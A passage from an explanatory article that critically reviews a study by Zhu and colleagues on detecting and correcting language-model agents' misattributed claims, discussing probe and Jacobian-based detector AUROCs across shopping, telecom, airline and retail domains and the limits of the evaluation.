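The difference could be chance, since the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs overlap (66% to 77% and 71% to 81%). But the limit clearly didn't bring a large improvement, probably because hiding the other products' pages doesn't help detect claims that came from the shopper's request. In the researchers' larger sample, most of Qwen's shopping errors restated that request, and fewer than a third gave a value from another product.

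The limited checker also missed 64 errors, accepting claims that the chosen product's evidence didn't support, perhaps because the features seemed plausible for that kind of product. Requiring the checker to cite its evidence seems to have helped, since that version caught 79% of the errors, although it also rejected more correct claims.

So separating evidence by entity may still be useful despite this result. For the metoprolol sentence, hiding metformin's label removes the text that could mislead a checker. A fair test would need many errors of that kind, scored separately.

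### Other domains and practical requirements

The new detector's advantage is clear only in shopping. In the three customer-service domains, the linear probe alone had AUROCs of 94% (telecom), 83% (airline) and 87% (retail), and the Jacobian score was weaker in all three.

Zhu and colleagues also built a version that checks whether the hidden state favors the value in the right record, which for metoprolol would be breakdown by the liver. This seems closer to what a misattribution detector should do, but it reached only 89.8% in shopping and was no better than the probe in the other domains. In shopping, it had a usable value for 48 of the 274 claims and used the probe for the rest.

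The method requires labeled examples. The researchers used 970 claims to train and tune the shopping detector. A hospital that wanted to catch the metoprolol error would probably have to label claims about drugs. It would also need access to the model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give their customers.

A detector could perhaps use the hidden states of an open model as it reads a closed model's text. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes on one open model and used them on text from another, the AUROC was usually within 2 to 4 points of the AUROC on the first model's own text. Nobody has shown that this works for the new detector, which reads the state of the agent that chose the product and saw all the records.

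The test set also had no purely invented claims, so it can't show whether the detector responds specifically to misattribution or to any unsupported claim. And because the agents always had records to read, the results don't show how well the detector would catch a metoprolol error that a model wrote from memory.

### Correcting the flagged claims

Zhu and colleagues paired the detector with a program that repairs the agent's finished answer. For each flagged claim, the program looks for the same attribute in the record of the entity the agent chose. If it finds a value, a small language model rewrites the claim with that value. If it doesn't, the program can delete the claim. For example, given the Toprol-XL label, the program could change "excreted unchanged in the urine" to "mostly broken down by the liver". The program never changes the chosen entity, so it can't correct the agent's choice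 of the wrong drug.

In shopping, the share of answers with at least one error fell from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers contained 80.7% as many claims as the originals. That percentage covers all claims, correct or not, so it isn't the share of correct claims that survived. In a separate comparison, using the new detector to choose which claims to correct left 95% of answers free of errors but kept only 63% of the correct claims, while using the probe alone left 91% free of errors and kept 73%.

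When the probe chose which claims to repair, the program deleted most of them. The probe flagged 187 of the 274 test claims, of which the program deleted at least 125 and rewrote 57. People checked all 57 rewrites and found that evidence about the right product supported each one.

The drop to 6.2% is less certain, because the researchers judged the corrected answers with the same scoring procedure they had developed to find errors, and people made only spot checks. If the procedure can't detect a certain kind of error, the corrector may leave it in and the evaluation may miss it too. An independent check of all the corrected answers would give a more reliable figure.

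The results also varied by domain. The error rate fell from 20.1% to 1.1% for the airline and from 3.1% to 0.4% in retail, but only from 52.4% to 47.6% in telecom. Telecom is the most relevant of the three to misattribution, because every error the researchers had counted for Qwen there was a value from another entity.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor telecom result to a lack of suitable replacement values. But the corrected answers contained about as many claims as the originals, so the program must have left in many errors that it could have deleted. Deleting every flagged claim cut the telecom error rate to 1.6% but removed about half the claims.
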